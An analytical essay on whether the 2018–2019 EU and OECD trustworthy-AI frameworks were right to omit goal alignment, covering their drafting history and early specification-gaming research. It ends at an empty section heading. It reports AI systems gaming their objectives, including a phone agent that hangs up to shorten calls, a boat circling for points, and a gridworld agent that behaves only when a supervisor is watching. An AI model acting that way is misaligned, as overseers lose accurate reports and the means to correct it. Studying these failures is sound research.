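# Was it defensible to leave goal alignment out of the trustworthy AI frameworks of 2018–2019?

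## What was left out, and how a past omission can be judged

A trustworthy AI framework is an official or semi-official text that lists the properties an artificial intelligence system should have to deserve people's trust. Two such frameworks appeared in the spring of 2019. The first came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of 52 people that the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up in June 2018. The group presented its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019, and the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) gives the official summary. The second was the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), adopted on 22 May by ministers of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies.

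Both texts cover privacy, fairness, safety, the environment and the right to an explanation, but neither lists goal alignment, the property that a system's goals match the goals people meant it to have. People make a well-documented error when they judge past decisions, so deciding whether the drafters had good reason to leave it out requires some definitions first, and then some rules for answering the question.

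### What goal alignment is

An AI system has goal alignment when the goals it actually pursues match those its developers, users or society intend. A system's goal here is whatever its behaviour regularly brings about, so it need not have a mind to pursue one. When engineers train a system to raise some score, for example, it comes to behave in whatever ways raise that score.

Suppose a broadband company installs an automated phone agent for customers whose connection has failed. The company wants the faults fixed. Fixed faults are hard to count, so its engineers train the agent to shorten the average call, assuming that a call ends sooner once the fault is fixed. But a call also ends sooner if the agent tells the customer to restart the router and hangs up. Training favours that behaviour because it shortens every call, even though it leaves the faults unfixed.

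This agent may have every other desirable property. Reliability means that a system works consistently, and the agent consistently hangs up on everyone. Security means that a system resists attack, and nobody has compromised this one. Human oversight means that people can watch a system and intervene. A supervisor can switch the agent off at any time, but she has no reason to because her screen shows call times improving. More reliability would make things worse, since an agent that sometimes failed to hang up would sometimes fix a fault. Conversely, an agent with exactly the right goal can still crash, be hacked or lack an off switch.

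A supervisor who saw the right figures would catch the problem, so a drafter could argue in good faith that a strong oversight requirement already covers much of what an alignment requirement would. The definition also doesn't say whose intentions count. If the company only ever wanted cheap phone support, the agent does what its owner intended but fails its callers, and a text that requires "alignment" without naming a party doesn't settle whose intentions the agent should follow.

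### The two lists

The Guidelines describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, sets out how the expert group, which she coordinated, moved from the abstract to the concrete. One chapter names four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The next derives seven requirements from them, and a third turns the requirements into a list of questions for practitioners. The seven requirements are:

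1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and keep proper control over the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: respect for privacy, with controls on the quality of data and on access to it.
4. Transparency: people can trace and understand the system's decisions, and know that they are dealing with a machine.
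5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: no unfair bias, and access for everyone regardless of disability.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: benefit to all human beings, including future generations.
7. Accountability: auditing, clear responsibility and a route to redress.

The OECD has five principles. As they stand since a revision in 2024, which expanded some of the headings, they cover:

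1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
2. Human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy among them.
3. Transparency and explainability.
4. Robustness, security and safety.
5. Accountability.

The frameworks imply goal alignment only on a generous reading. The OECD's robustness principle includes the phrase "function appropriately", and a phone agent that hangs up on people arguably does not. But words like "accurate" and "reliable" need a target, and a developer will naturally use the one the engineers wrote down. If that target is short calls, an agent that hangs up on people meets it very well.

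Definitions of AI from the same period also took the system's goal as given. The expert group's definition, which the University of Bergen's *What is artificial intelligence?* quotes, describes systems that decide on the best actions to achieve "the given goal". The OECD's original definition referred to objectives that humans define. The OECD dropped that reference in 2023, as Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* noted, and its definition now refers to "explicit or implicit objectives". A definition that takes the goal as given offers no natural place to ask whether the system has the right one, though it doesn't show that the drafters had never thought about systems with the wrong goal.

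Neither text was legally binding. An OECD recommendation does carry a political commitment and an expectation that governments will do their best to follow it. The Commission had asked the expert group for non-binding guidelines, and Smuha points out that such groups have no power to make binding rules. Leaving an item out therefore exempted nobody from a legal duty, and adding one would have placed little burden on companies. Later lawmakers could, however, borrow vocabulary from the lists. FERMA, a risk managers' association, remarked when the Guidelines came out that they could shape future EU legislation, and the OECD reports that countries use its principles to write policies and build frameworks for AI risk. If the omission did damage, it was probably by influencing later law and policy.

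### Three things that "including alignment" could have meant

Critics and defenders of the 2019 texts can easily talk past each other, because alignment could have entered them in at least three forms.

Goal alignment could have been included as a warning about the future. Much of the worry about misaligned goals concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine able to learn any intellectual task that a human can. The warning would have been that such machines might one day exist and might pursue goals that nobody intended. It would have required no action from anyone, but it would have committed its signatories to a contested forecast, which the expert group argued about until its last meeting.

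The frameworks could have included goal alignment as a principle, on the same level as fairness or transparency, by stating that AI systems should pursue the goals that the people responsible for them intend. This principle doesn't depend on any view about AGI, since the phone agent already violates it. The wording is vague, but so is "fairness", which the frameworks included anyway, and later drafters can make a vague principle more specific.

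Goal alignment could also have entered the frameworks as a requirement that someone could test on the systems then in use. Such a requirement states who must do what, and what evidence would show a breach. For the phone agent, it might oblige the company to write down the agent's purpose, check a sample of calls for faults actually fixed, and compare that figure with the call times. This form is the most useful. It is also the most demanding, because someone has to know how to run the check on systems far more complex than a phone agent.

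The Guidelines had room for any of the three. They contain a chapter of principles and a list of practical questions, and they close with a set of "critical concerns" that includes covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons. A warning about AGI would have fitted there. The drafters' reasons for leaving out goal alignment must therefore concern its substance, not the format of the document.

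Those reasons may not apply equally to every form. Doubt about whether AGI will arrive is a good reason to leave out a warning about AGI, but no reason to leave out a principle that applies to phone agents. A lack of good measuring methods is a strong reason to leave out a testable requirement, but a very weak reason to leave out a warning. The drafters may well have been right about one form and wrong about another, and a single verdict on "the omission" would hide that.

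### Three tests of a defensible choice

The test is whether the choice was reasonable given the information available at the time. Published work counts as available even if few of the drafters had read it, because a panel of 52 experts that held a public consultation and received over 500 comments could learn a good deal by asking. Anything researchers discovered after the spring of 2019 does not count.

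Leaving something out is a mistake only if the drafters could have produced a better text. The expert group had nine months and had to aim for consensus. It could not have adopted a strong alignment clause that half its members would have refused to sign, but it may have been able to adopt a weaker one.

It is hard to tell what harm the omission caused. Suppose a later law contains no duty concerning a system's goals. Its drafters may have taken their list of topics from the 2019 texts, in which case the omission contributed to the harm. Or they may have considered alignment independently and rejected it for their own reasons, in which case the law would have had the same gap whatever the expert group and the OECD had written.

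A choice that was reasonable given what was known at the time can still do harm through bad luck, and a careless choice can turn out harmless. Harm is therefore much stronger evidence of how much a decision mattered than of whether it was a good one.

### Outcome bias

The classic evidence comes from *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988). In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases and rated the quality of the thinking behind each decision, from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the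 man dies in the other.

The physician knew the same things in both versions, yet the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, decisions with good outcomes scored 0.70 higher. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count in such ratings. Seven said no but showed the bias anyway.

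The original study had only twenty students, and each saw both versions of a case, so many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, reran the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Ratings after good and bad outcomes differed by roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 in the original. Among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64, though with a wide margin of error.

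This is a bias because the outcome doesn't change how good the choice was. If a physician makes the same choice for a hundred such patients, about eight will die, but the choice was no worse in those eight cases, because the evidence and the odds were the same in all hundred. Baron and Hershey quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who says a decision is "therefore a bet", to be judged by its stakes and its odds.

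Edwards's remark does not excuse the 2019 drafters. If a decision is a bet, defending it requires more than showing that trouble was unlikely. A drafter who thought misaligned AI improbable still had to weigh how bad it would be, and what downsides there were to including a sentence about it.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to the 2019 case. They asked 40 people to judge a series of gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. In one, a man takes a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300, and then learns what the gamble would have paid. Raters gave his choice 15.1 when the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when he would have won, so the outcome of the option he rejected affected how they judged the one he took. Critics of the frameworks also imagine a rejected option, a text that named alignment, and they can imagine that it worked. But nobody knows what a 2019 alignment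 clause would have achieved, whereas the man in the experiment was told the result of the gamble.

A related error is hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey cite the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who found in 1975 that people who know an outcome overestimate how likely it would have seemed to someone who didn't. Readers today who find it obvious that the goals of AI systems would become a matter for regulators may think so partly because they know what happened after 2019.

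Outcomes are still fair evidence for some purposes. When nobody knows what the decision maker knew, a disaster is a reasonable first sign of a bad decision, which is why governments investigate plane crashes. That justification is weaker here, since the expert group published its first draft, many of the comments on it and its replies, so anyone can see what information and options the group had. Outcomes also help people estimate how similar decisions will turn out, so events since 2019 are a good guide for whoever drafts the next framework.

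The analogy with the experiments is limited, because the physician knew that the risk was 8%, whereas in 2019 there was no agreed figure for the risk from misaligned systems. The OECD conceded in its preamble that the implications of future AI "may be hard to foresee". Judging the drafters on the information they had therefore means asking which views were reasonable to hold, and whether the texts made sense given the range of those views.

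### Collingridge's dilemma

That uncertainty is typical of young technologies. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, a technology is easy to change because few people depend on it and little money has been invested in it, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say how it should develop. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

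The dilemma supports both sides of this argument. A defender of the 2019 texts can say that the drafters were writing when little was known and were right not to regulate a guess. A critic can reply that adding a sentence at that stage would have taken almost no effort, and that waiting for certainty means waiting until action is hard. Who is right depends on how goal alignment would have been included. A testable requirement written in ignorance might have tied developers to useless checks for years, but it is harder to see what a one-line principle would have locked in.

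Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later. By that standard both frameworks did fairly well. Smuha calls the Guidelines a living document. The OECD built in a review after five years, and used it in 2024 to add that people should be able to override, repair or decommission systems that "exhibit undesired behaviour". This is closer to oversight than to alignment, but it shows that the list could be changed. Gaps do less harm in a text that is easy to correct, provided the correction comes before others build on it. The EU had little time for this, because the Commission proposed its binding law, the AI Act, in April 2021, two years after the Guidelines.

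## How the EU and OECD texts came to leave alignment out, 2018–2019

The expert group wrote about alignment once, in a footnote to the first draft of its Guidelines, published on 18 December 2018. The footnote mentioned machines that might lose "alignment with human values". The final Guidelines came out less than four months later without it, after a dispute that lasted until the group's last meeting. But the members were arguing about whether to mention artificial general intelligence, not about whether a system's goals should match the goals people meant it to have. The two versions of the text, and the accounts of people who worked on it, show how the broader question was left out.

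### The footnote in the December draft

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) ended its chapter on principles with a list of "critical concerns". Four dealt with things companies and governments were already doing or building: identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, the scoring of citizens, and lethal autonomous weapons. Section 5.5 covered longer-term concerns. In an opening notice, the group said that the section had proven "highly controversial" and that members had not agreed on whether, or how far, its contents were a concern, and asked the public for views.

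The section was one paragraph with four footnotes. The group wrote that all current AI works in a single domain and needs trained scientists and engineers "to precisely specify its targets". It said that later systems might include machines with subjective experience, machines that form their own moral judgments and act on them, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. The group called these scenarios speculative and granted that their probability might be very low, but it thought they deserved attention because the harm could be very high. It proposed funding research to reduce the uncertainty. The group was weighing the stakes as well as the odds, which is the sort of reasoning Edwards called for in the remark about bets.

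In footnote 20, the group explained the worry about AGI. Even if engineers gave a machine exactly the right goal, the machine might design a more capable successor, which would design another, with no human checking each step. A small change to the goal in any generation would carry over to all later ones. The group argued that careful designers could not prevent this, because nothing in such a process guarantees that the goal stays the same.

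That is a real alignment problem, but a narrow one, because it assumes that the designers got the goal right at the start. The broadband company's engineers got it wrong on the first day. The group added that the problem "does not yet apply to current AI systems", which was true of runaway self-improvement, since no system in 2018 was capable of it. But a reader new to the subject would have concluded that misaligned goals in general were a matter for the distant future, and nothing else in the draft corrected that impression.

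So alignment entered the drafting process as a detail of the AGI warning. Anyone who removed the warning would also remove alignment, whatever they thought about the goals of ordinary software.

### What changed by April

The final Guidelines still have a paragraph on longer-term concerns. The group cut it down and changed what it committed the members to.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
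|---|---|---|
| Systems of the day | Engineers "precisely specify" their targets | The same |
| Future systems | Three examples in the main text, with a footnote on each | Examples in footnote 76 only, which adds that many members think them unrealistic |
| Alignment | Footnote 20: self-improving AGI might lose it | No mention |
| What to do | Keep the concerns in view and put resources into research on them | Keep the concerns in view and assess them regularly |

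In footnote 76, the members say they disagree about whether the paragraph above it has a realistic subject, which is odd in a set of guidelines. They could all sign the guidelines because members who took AGI seriously kept a paragraph asking for regular assessment, and members who didn't could point to the footnote.

The group also moved the concerns out of the first chapter. In December they appeared there, next to the principles, and the group told practitioners in its summary of the chapter to "remain vigilant" about them. In April they appeared in a closing section of examples, after the three chapters that make up the framework.

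Other parts of the text changed far more. The group cut the December draft's ten requirements to seven in the final version. It merged robustness with safety, and accessibility with non-discrimination, and gave societal and environmental well-being a new heading of its own. It also reduced the five principles to four by dropping beneficence, the principle that developers should design AI systems to improve people's well-being. Since the group was still changing the list in early 2019 and was willing to add a heading, a lack of room or a rule against late additions can't explain why it didn't add one for alignment.

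The drafters also had a source that named alignment, though indirectly. They took their principles from AI4People, which had sorted several earlier lists under four headings from medical ethics and added a fifth, explicability. One of those lists, the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, includes an entry headed "Value Alignment", but AI4People's list has no such entry. The four medical headings cover doing good, avoiding harm, respecting the patient's choices and treating people fairly. None covers the possibility that a doctor is unknowingly trying to achieve the wrong thing. In a list built on those headings, problems with a machine's goals will tend to end up under harm or fairness, where they look like side effects.

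### Why precise targets do not settle the matter

The sentence about engineers and their targets appears in both versions, so both sides could evidently accept it. It is a fair reply to people who fear that machines will invent their own ambitions, since no system of 2018 chose its own aims in that way. But it misleads readers who take it to mean that the goals of current systems are under control.

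Training needs a numerical objective. The phone agent's engineers specified one precisely, but it was only a stand-in for what they wanted, and the better the training works, the more the agent exploits the difference. This sort of misalignment therefore normally arises when competent people specify an objective precisely, and making the same objective more precise doesn't help.

Engineers also specify less than the sentence suggests. When they train a system on examples, they choose the data and a measure of success, and the training process finds whatever patterns raise that measure. Suppose the company instead trains its agent to imitate past calls that customers rated highly. If most of those calls were short and about easy faults, the agent may learn to be brief even when the fault is hard, although nobody set brevity as a target this time.

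The expert group knew about this mechanism. In the draft's discussion of non-discrimination, the group explains that machine learning algorithms look for regularities in data and so will also follow patterns that come from biased or incomplete data. A hiring system that learns from a firm's past decisions may come to prefer men, although its engineers only asked it to find good candidates. The group rightly treated this as a problem of fairness, but the same mechanism can just as easily produce a preference for brief calls, which nobody would report as discrimination. The general point, that a trained system may end up pursuing something its makers never meant, was close to what the group had already written, and it contradicts the sentence in section 5.5.

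The High-Level Expert Group on AI (2019) could have corrected this when it revised its definition of AI after the consultation. It published the revised definition as a separate paper on the same day as the Guidelines, but still took the system's goal as given.

### Alignment under other names

A defender of the Guidelines can reply that the High-Level Expert Group on AI dealt with the substance of alignment and avoided only the word. Several phrases in the group's December draft come close. The draft defined safety as making sure that a system "will indeed do what it is supposed to do", without harm to users, resources or the environment. It asked for testing throughout a system's life, especially after release, to ensure that the system behaves as intended. In discussing human oversight, it added that systems must continue to do so "when feedback signals become sparser".

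That last phrase precisely describes an alignment problem. A feedback signal is the information a system receives about how well it is doing. If the broadband company asks every customer whether the fault is gone, its agent gets a useful signal. If only one customer in fifty answers, the agent has very little information to act on in the other forty-nine cases, and the engineers can't be sure what it has learned to do in them. The group noticed this problem but gave it only one sentence, without explaining it or offering a method for dealing with it.

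The draft came closest to a principle of goal alignment in its requirement on human autonomy. The group wrote that search engines, recommender systems and virtual assistants should support the user's own preferences, and that the user's well-being, as the user defines it, should be "central to system functionality". The requirement therefore specified whose intentions count, which a demand for alignment alone leaves open. A video service that trains its recommender to maximise viewing time would fall short if its users said they wanted to watch less. In the final list, autonomy became part of "human agency and oversight", which the European Commission summarises as allowing people to make informed decisions, although a user can be well informed about a recommender that works against her.

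The draft's explicability principle could also have exposed bad targets. It let people ask for evidence of the instructions behind a system's decisions, including what the system was meant to predict or discover. A customer who kept getting cut off could in principle have learned that the agent's target was short calls, but nothing in the principle obliged the company to change that target.

The group divided trustworthy AI into "ethical purpose" and technical robustness. According to the draft's glossary, "ethical purpose" concerns whether the people who develop, deploy and use AI respect fundamental rights, not the purpose of the system itself. Where those people mean well and the system still does harm, the group blamed a "lack of technological mastery" and turned to robustness. The draft mentions a system departing from its original purpose only as a result of hacking. The company's engineers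 had decent intentions and ample technical skill, and nobody hacked their system, so neither category covers their mistake.

The final Guidelines come closest to goal alignment in the requirement on robustness and safety, where the group asks developers to build systems that "reliably behave as intended". Like "accurate" and "reliable", this phrase has to be judged against some standard, and engineers normally use the specification. A sympathetic lawyer could have read "intended" as what the company wanted, rather than what it specified, and derived a duty of alignment, but a developer who had never heard of the problem would not have learned about it from this wording.

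This partly supports the defence. The drafters cared whether systems do what people intend, and said so in several places. But they never asked developers to consider that the target itself might be wrong, which is what goal alignment adds to robustness.

### The dispute inside the group

Smuha gives the fullest account of the drafting. The group had six months to write a first draft and three more to revise it, while also working on a second report on policy and investment. It met nine times. Its rules called for consensus, with a vote only if that failed, and any member could refuse to sign and could publish a dissent.

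The public consultation did not settle the question the draft had raised. Smuha found that the more than 500 comments flatly contradicted each other on some topics, and she calls AGI and artificial moral agents the "most blatant example". Commenters disagreed about whether to include such concerns and how to describe them, and so did the group's own members. The members argued about the subject until the last hour of the last meeting, on 18 and 19 March 2019, and discussed it more than any other point.

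According to Smuha, most members agreed that assessing long-term risks was important, but they disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents were such risks or would never exist. Resolving that disagreement would not have settled anything about the goals of existing systems.

When commenters agreed, the group acted on their comments. Several asked what to do when principles conflict, so the group wrote a new section on trade-offs. Many complained that the draft confused ethics with law, so the group set up a small legal task force to review the text and made lawfulness a separate component of trustworthy AI. Smuha mentions no comment, as a point of either agreement or disagreement, that asked for a principle or requirement on the goals of current systems. There may well have been one among the more than 500 submissions, but she did not think the topic worth recording.

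The need for consensus also affected the outcome. A majority vote would have either kept or removed the AGI passage, but because the members needed consensus, they cut it back until nobody objected strongly enough to hold up the whole document. All 52 members signed and nobody wrote a dissent, although the Guidelines state at the front that not every member agrees with every sentence. The signatures therefore show that the members found the result acceptable, but not that they thought alignment was unimportant.

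The timetable is a better excuse for omitting a testable requirement than for omitting a principle. The drafters had planned to try their list of practical questions on a few real cases before publishing it, but they ran out of time. Since they couldn't test the checks they already had, they couldn't have developed and tested a new one for systems' goals. A one-sentence principle would have taken much less time to write, though someone would have had to propose it.

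### Metzinger's protest and the reported threat to withdraw

The most outspoken critic inside the group was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. In his slides for a European Parliament panel on 19 March, the day the final meeting ended, Metzinger (2019) called the Guidelines "much better than anything China or the USA have", but also dominated by industry, short-sighted, and weak on concrete recommendations. He listed AGI among the "unsolved issues", together with artificial consciousness and the group's handling of explicability. He counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers in the whole group.

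His complaint about industry is best documented for a different part of the text, the "red lines", or uses of AI that nobody in Europe should be allowed to pursue. For *No red lines*, an article published in English by the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, the journalists Klöver and Fanta interviewed Metzinger and other members. Metzinger told them that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define these red lines. After holding workshops, the two proposed several, including autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. He said industry representatives then pressed for the term to be removed, and the final text uses "concerns" and "tensions" instead. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, gave a similar account and named the head of the trade association Digitaleurope, who declined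 to comment, as a driving force.

Klöver and Fanta give a different account of the long-term risks. The objections they report came from two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who allegedly threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. The threat remains an allegation, because the article quotes neither of them and the only member it cites on this section is Metzinger, who had lost the argument. The same passage also makes a clear mistake in claiming that the section on long-term risks "disappeared completely". The paragraph is still there in shortened form, and Klöver and Fanta go on to quote its footnote.

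The report fits what Smuha observed as coordinator. She writes that on the most controversial points, including AGI, the dividing lines often bore no relation to the stakeholder groups. Her position gave her some reason to present the process kindly, just as Metzinger's gave him reason to present it harshly, but their accounts support each other on this point. The ethics guidelines would also have been hard to publish if Dignum and Floridi had walked out, because they were the group's best-known ethicists and had co-written the AI4People paper from which the draft took its principles.

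The strongest reported opposition to the paragraph on alignment came from scholars who thought it unrealistic, which counts against the simple story that companies removed it to protect their profits. Some of these scholars may also have worried that discussing machines that didn't exist would reflect badly on the rest of the document. Industry pressure is a plausible explanation for the loss of the red lines, which would have ruled out products, but the alignment paragraph didn't threaten any company's sales in 2019.

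One more attempt to strengthen the text involved Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of advanced AI. He was not a member of the group but had commented on the draft in January. In his blog post *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) recalls that he and Metzinger worked on some passages for the Guidelines towards the end, without success "as regards what actually ended up in the final version". The post doesn't give the wording, so the passages may have been about the goals of current systems, or just another warning about AGI.

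The rest of the post makes a warning more likely. Häggström quotes an article Metzinger wrote for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, in which he called the Guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best text in the world on its subject. Metzinger listed the substance "at the level of long-term risks" among the things that had been destroyed. Klöver and Fanta report that he conceded the scenarios were very unlikely but wanted them included because the group shouldn't ignore them. So even the member who fought hardest for the passage defended it as a precaution against remote possibilities. His opponents could answer by denying those possibilities, but they would have needed a different answer to a colleague who pointed to a recommender system in use that year.

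### What the specialists asked for

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research group at the University of Cambridge that studies threats to humanity's survival, was the outside organisation most likely to demand an alignment requirement. *CSER advice to EU High-Level Expert Group on AI*, a response to the consultation by two of the centre's researchers, Avin and Belfield, praised the draft for including "robustness" and "safety" but did not ask for a requirement on alignment.

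CSER's *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) concentrates on methods for putting the existing requirements into practice. It groups its suggestions into four areas: learning from the cybersecurity community, exploring different models of openness in research, promoting a culture of responsibility, and developing technological and policy solutions. The four areas come from an earlier report on the malicious use of AI, to which CSER had contributed. Malicious use is a separate problem from misalignment, because a system that helps a criminal may be doing exactly what its user intends.

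The response is fairly strong evidence in the drafters' favour. A panel of 52 people with a nine-month deadline relies on specialists to point out what is missing. Avin and Belfield, specialists in catastrophic risk, commented on the draft without raising alignment, so it is hard to call the drafters negligent for overlooking it.

The two researchers' silence on alignment may not mean that they thought it unimportant. They may have regarded "robustness and safety" as already covering it, as people who worked on the problem commonly did. An expert who reads "behave as intended" will immediately think of misspecified targets, while a procurement officer will think of crashes. The researchers may also have judged that practical suggestions about security were more likely to be adopted than a new requirement. Either way, the drafters could respond only to what they received.

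Other critics were even further from the topic of alignment. AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, written with members of a Swiss research task force, rejected trustworthy AI as the guiding concept and criticised the group's composition and haste. Smuha reports similar objections, including that only people can be trustworthy and that voluntary ethics might substitute for law. Adding another property to the list would not have satisfied these critics, because they wanted the group to write a different kind of document.

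None of the participants' accounts describes a proposal to make goal alignment a principle for systems already in use, or a vote or argument that defeated one. The group considered the AGI warning at length and deliberately weakened it, but it appears to have left out the principle and the testable requirement without ever deciding to. In one respect, that is harder to defend than a deliberate omission, because the drafters can't claim to have considered the idea and rejected it on its merits. But an oversight that the consultation did not reveal is a smaller fault than rejecting good advice.

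### The OECD's definition

The quarrel in Brussels explains little about the OECD's principles, which ministers adopted in May 2019, six weeks after the Guidelines. The principles contain no counterpart to section 5.5 and no footnote recording a disagreement among the drafters. The clearest evidence of how the drafters thought about goals is their definition of AI.

Under the OECD's definition, AI systems work towards objectives that humans define, whereas the expert group's wording had left open who gives a system its goal. The OECD's definition covers where a goal comes from, but not whether it is the right goal. The phone agent therefore meets the definition fully, even though humans defined its objective badly. The wording sounds reassuring because readers will naturally suppose that if people define the objectives, people are in charge of them.

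The OECD's definition fits systems that learn from examples even less well. In the case of the hiring system that has come to prefer men, humans defined the objective as finding good candidates. Under the OECD's wording, that remains the objective, and the preference for men is a mistake in pursuing it. An official using the definition would file the case under fairness, or perhaps accuracy. She would have no reason to ask what the system was in fact selecting for, though asking would expose the problem whether or not a protected group is involved.

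The wording is reasonably defensible. A definition of this kind is meant to separate AI from other software, so that governments know what their policies apply to. It doesn't have to list everything that can go wrong, and in 2019 "objectives that humans define" identified the systems on the market well enough. The principles were the place to address bad objectives, but in them the OECD asked only that systems "function appropriately", which has the same weakness as the expert group's "behave as intended".

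## What an alignment requirement could have demanded in 2019

To ask for more than "behave as intended", the drafters would have had to tell developers what to do about a badly chosen objective. Researchers had been studying that problem for several years. By spring 2019 they could show that a particular system was exploiting its objective if they had a separate measure of what they wanted, but they couldn't show that a system's goals matched human values in general. So the drafters could reasonably have asked companies to look for misaligned goals, but not to guarantee that there were none.

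### The boat race and the cleaning robot

The phone agent's behaviour is called specification gaming, which means that a system satisfies the literal objective its makers gave it while defeating the purpose behind it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by getting round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress towards finishing the race, but the agent stayed in a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

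The researchers knew the boat's exact score and could see on the screen that it wasn't racing. They blamed the common habit of using "imperfect but easily measured proxies" for what people want. A proxy is a measure that stands in for the real goal, as short calls did for fixed faults.

A mathematical remedy for this fault had existed since 1999. The points for targets are a shaping reward, which is given along the way to make the final goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards are harmless if they work like changes in height on a hill. Each position *s* has a height Φ(*s*), and the agent receives Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) for moving from *s* to *s′* (leaving out the usual discount for later rewards). An agent that goes in a circle then gains nothing overall from shaping, because it ends at the height where it started. CoastRunners gives points for the same targets on every circuit, so circling earns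 more than racing. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, explained the boat's behaviour in these terms. An engineer in 2019 could have checked a hand-written reward for loops of this kind, but the check would not have helped the broadband company, which rewarded the wrong thing without creating a loop.

The general problem had been described in print before the boat example was published. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five kinds of accident in machine learning and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If its makers reward it for seeing no mess, it may close its eyes. If they reward it for using bleach, because it normally uses more bleach when it cleans more rooms, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this effect Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

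One of their examples was already a commercial product. An algorithm that places advertisements may show popular ones in larger type. Larger ads attract more clicks, so an ad that is briefly popular can stay on top permanently. The company wanted to use clicks to measure which ads were useful, but the clicks partly reflect the algorithm's earlier choices.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, deliberately left out superintelligent machines. They thought that extreme scenarios led to needless speculation and that researchers could study accidents without them. The expert group's draft needed this distinction between accidents and extreme scenarios. The paper had been public for two and a half years by then, and it is the best evidence that the drafters could have included a principle about the goals of existing systems.

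But a defender of the drafters can also quote Amodei and colleagues. They wrote that these problems might not occur in the fairly simple systems of the day, or that developers might correct them without much harm. For example, a company that noticed a broken ad loop would lose some revenue and fix it. Amodei and colleagues also thought that systems which only make recommendations to people "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm". But they warned that such faults often go unnoticed inside a larger system. Their suggested remedies included combining several rewards and planting "trip wires", tempting loopholes that raise an alarm if the system uses them. They proposed these as directions for research and said that a full solution seemed very difficult.

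### Tests with a hidden score

In late 2017, DeepMind researchers built something close to a compliance test. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small games on grids of at most ten squares by ten. Each game gives the agent a visible reward and also keeps a hidden score that measures how well the agent does what the designers actually want.

Their version of the boat race gives the agent 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile clockwise, and the hidden score counts its net progress round the track. An agent that steps back and forth on one tile collects as much reward as one that sails round, but makes no progress. In another game, the agent earns rewards for tomato plants that look watered. It can water them or put a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered.

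Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms on the games, with 20 runs of a million steps each, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score in the games where the two scores differ. This was expected, because neither algorithm had any mechanism for dealing with a faulty reward. Unlike the boat example, the games scored both the objective and the purpose, so anyone could repeat the test and measure the gap between them.

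The researchers suggested that later versions could become a standard test suite, but a regulator couldn't have used this version on commercial products. They had written each hidden score by hand for a single toy world, and they said that finding scores that carry over to other cases was mostly an open problem. They also pointed out that in real life the hidden score exists only implicitly, in the designer's wishes, and that even the designer can't access it. A drafter could have borrowed the method of comparing the target with a separate measure, but each company would have had to find its own measure.

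Another of the games shows how a system might defeat a testing rule. The agent can take a shortcut to the goal, but it loses 30 points for doing so only if a supervisor is present. She is there half the time, and the agent can tell when she is. If it learns to take the shortcut only when she is absent, it will pass every supervised test. Leike and colleagues compared this with the diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and behaved differently during them.

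In April 2018, Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote the gridworlds paper, published a list of 30 cases of specification gaming from other people's research, and contributors later sent in about 20 more. The list shows that the boat was not an isolated case. It can't show how common the problem was, because it leaves out the systems that worked. The cases are also mostly from games and simulations, so an official in 2018 could fairly have asked how many of them applied to products on the European market.

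### Learning the goal from people

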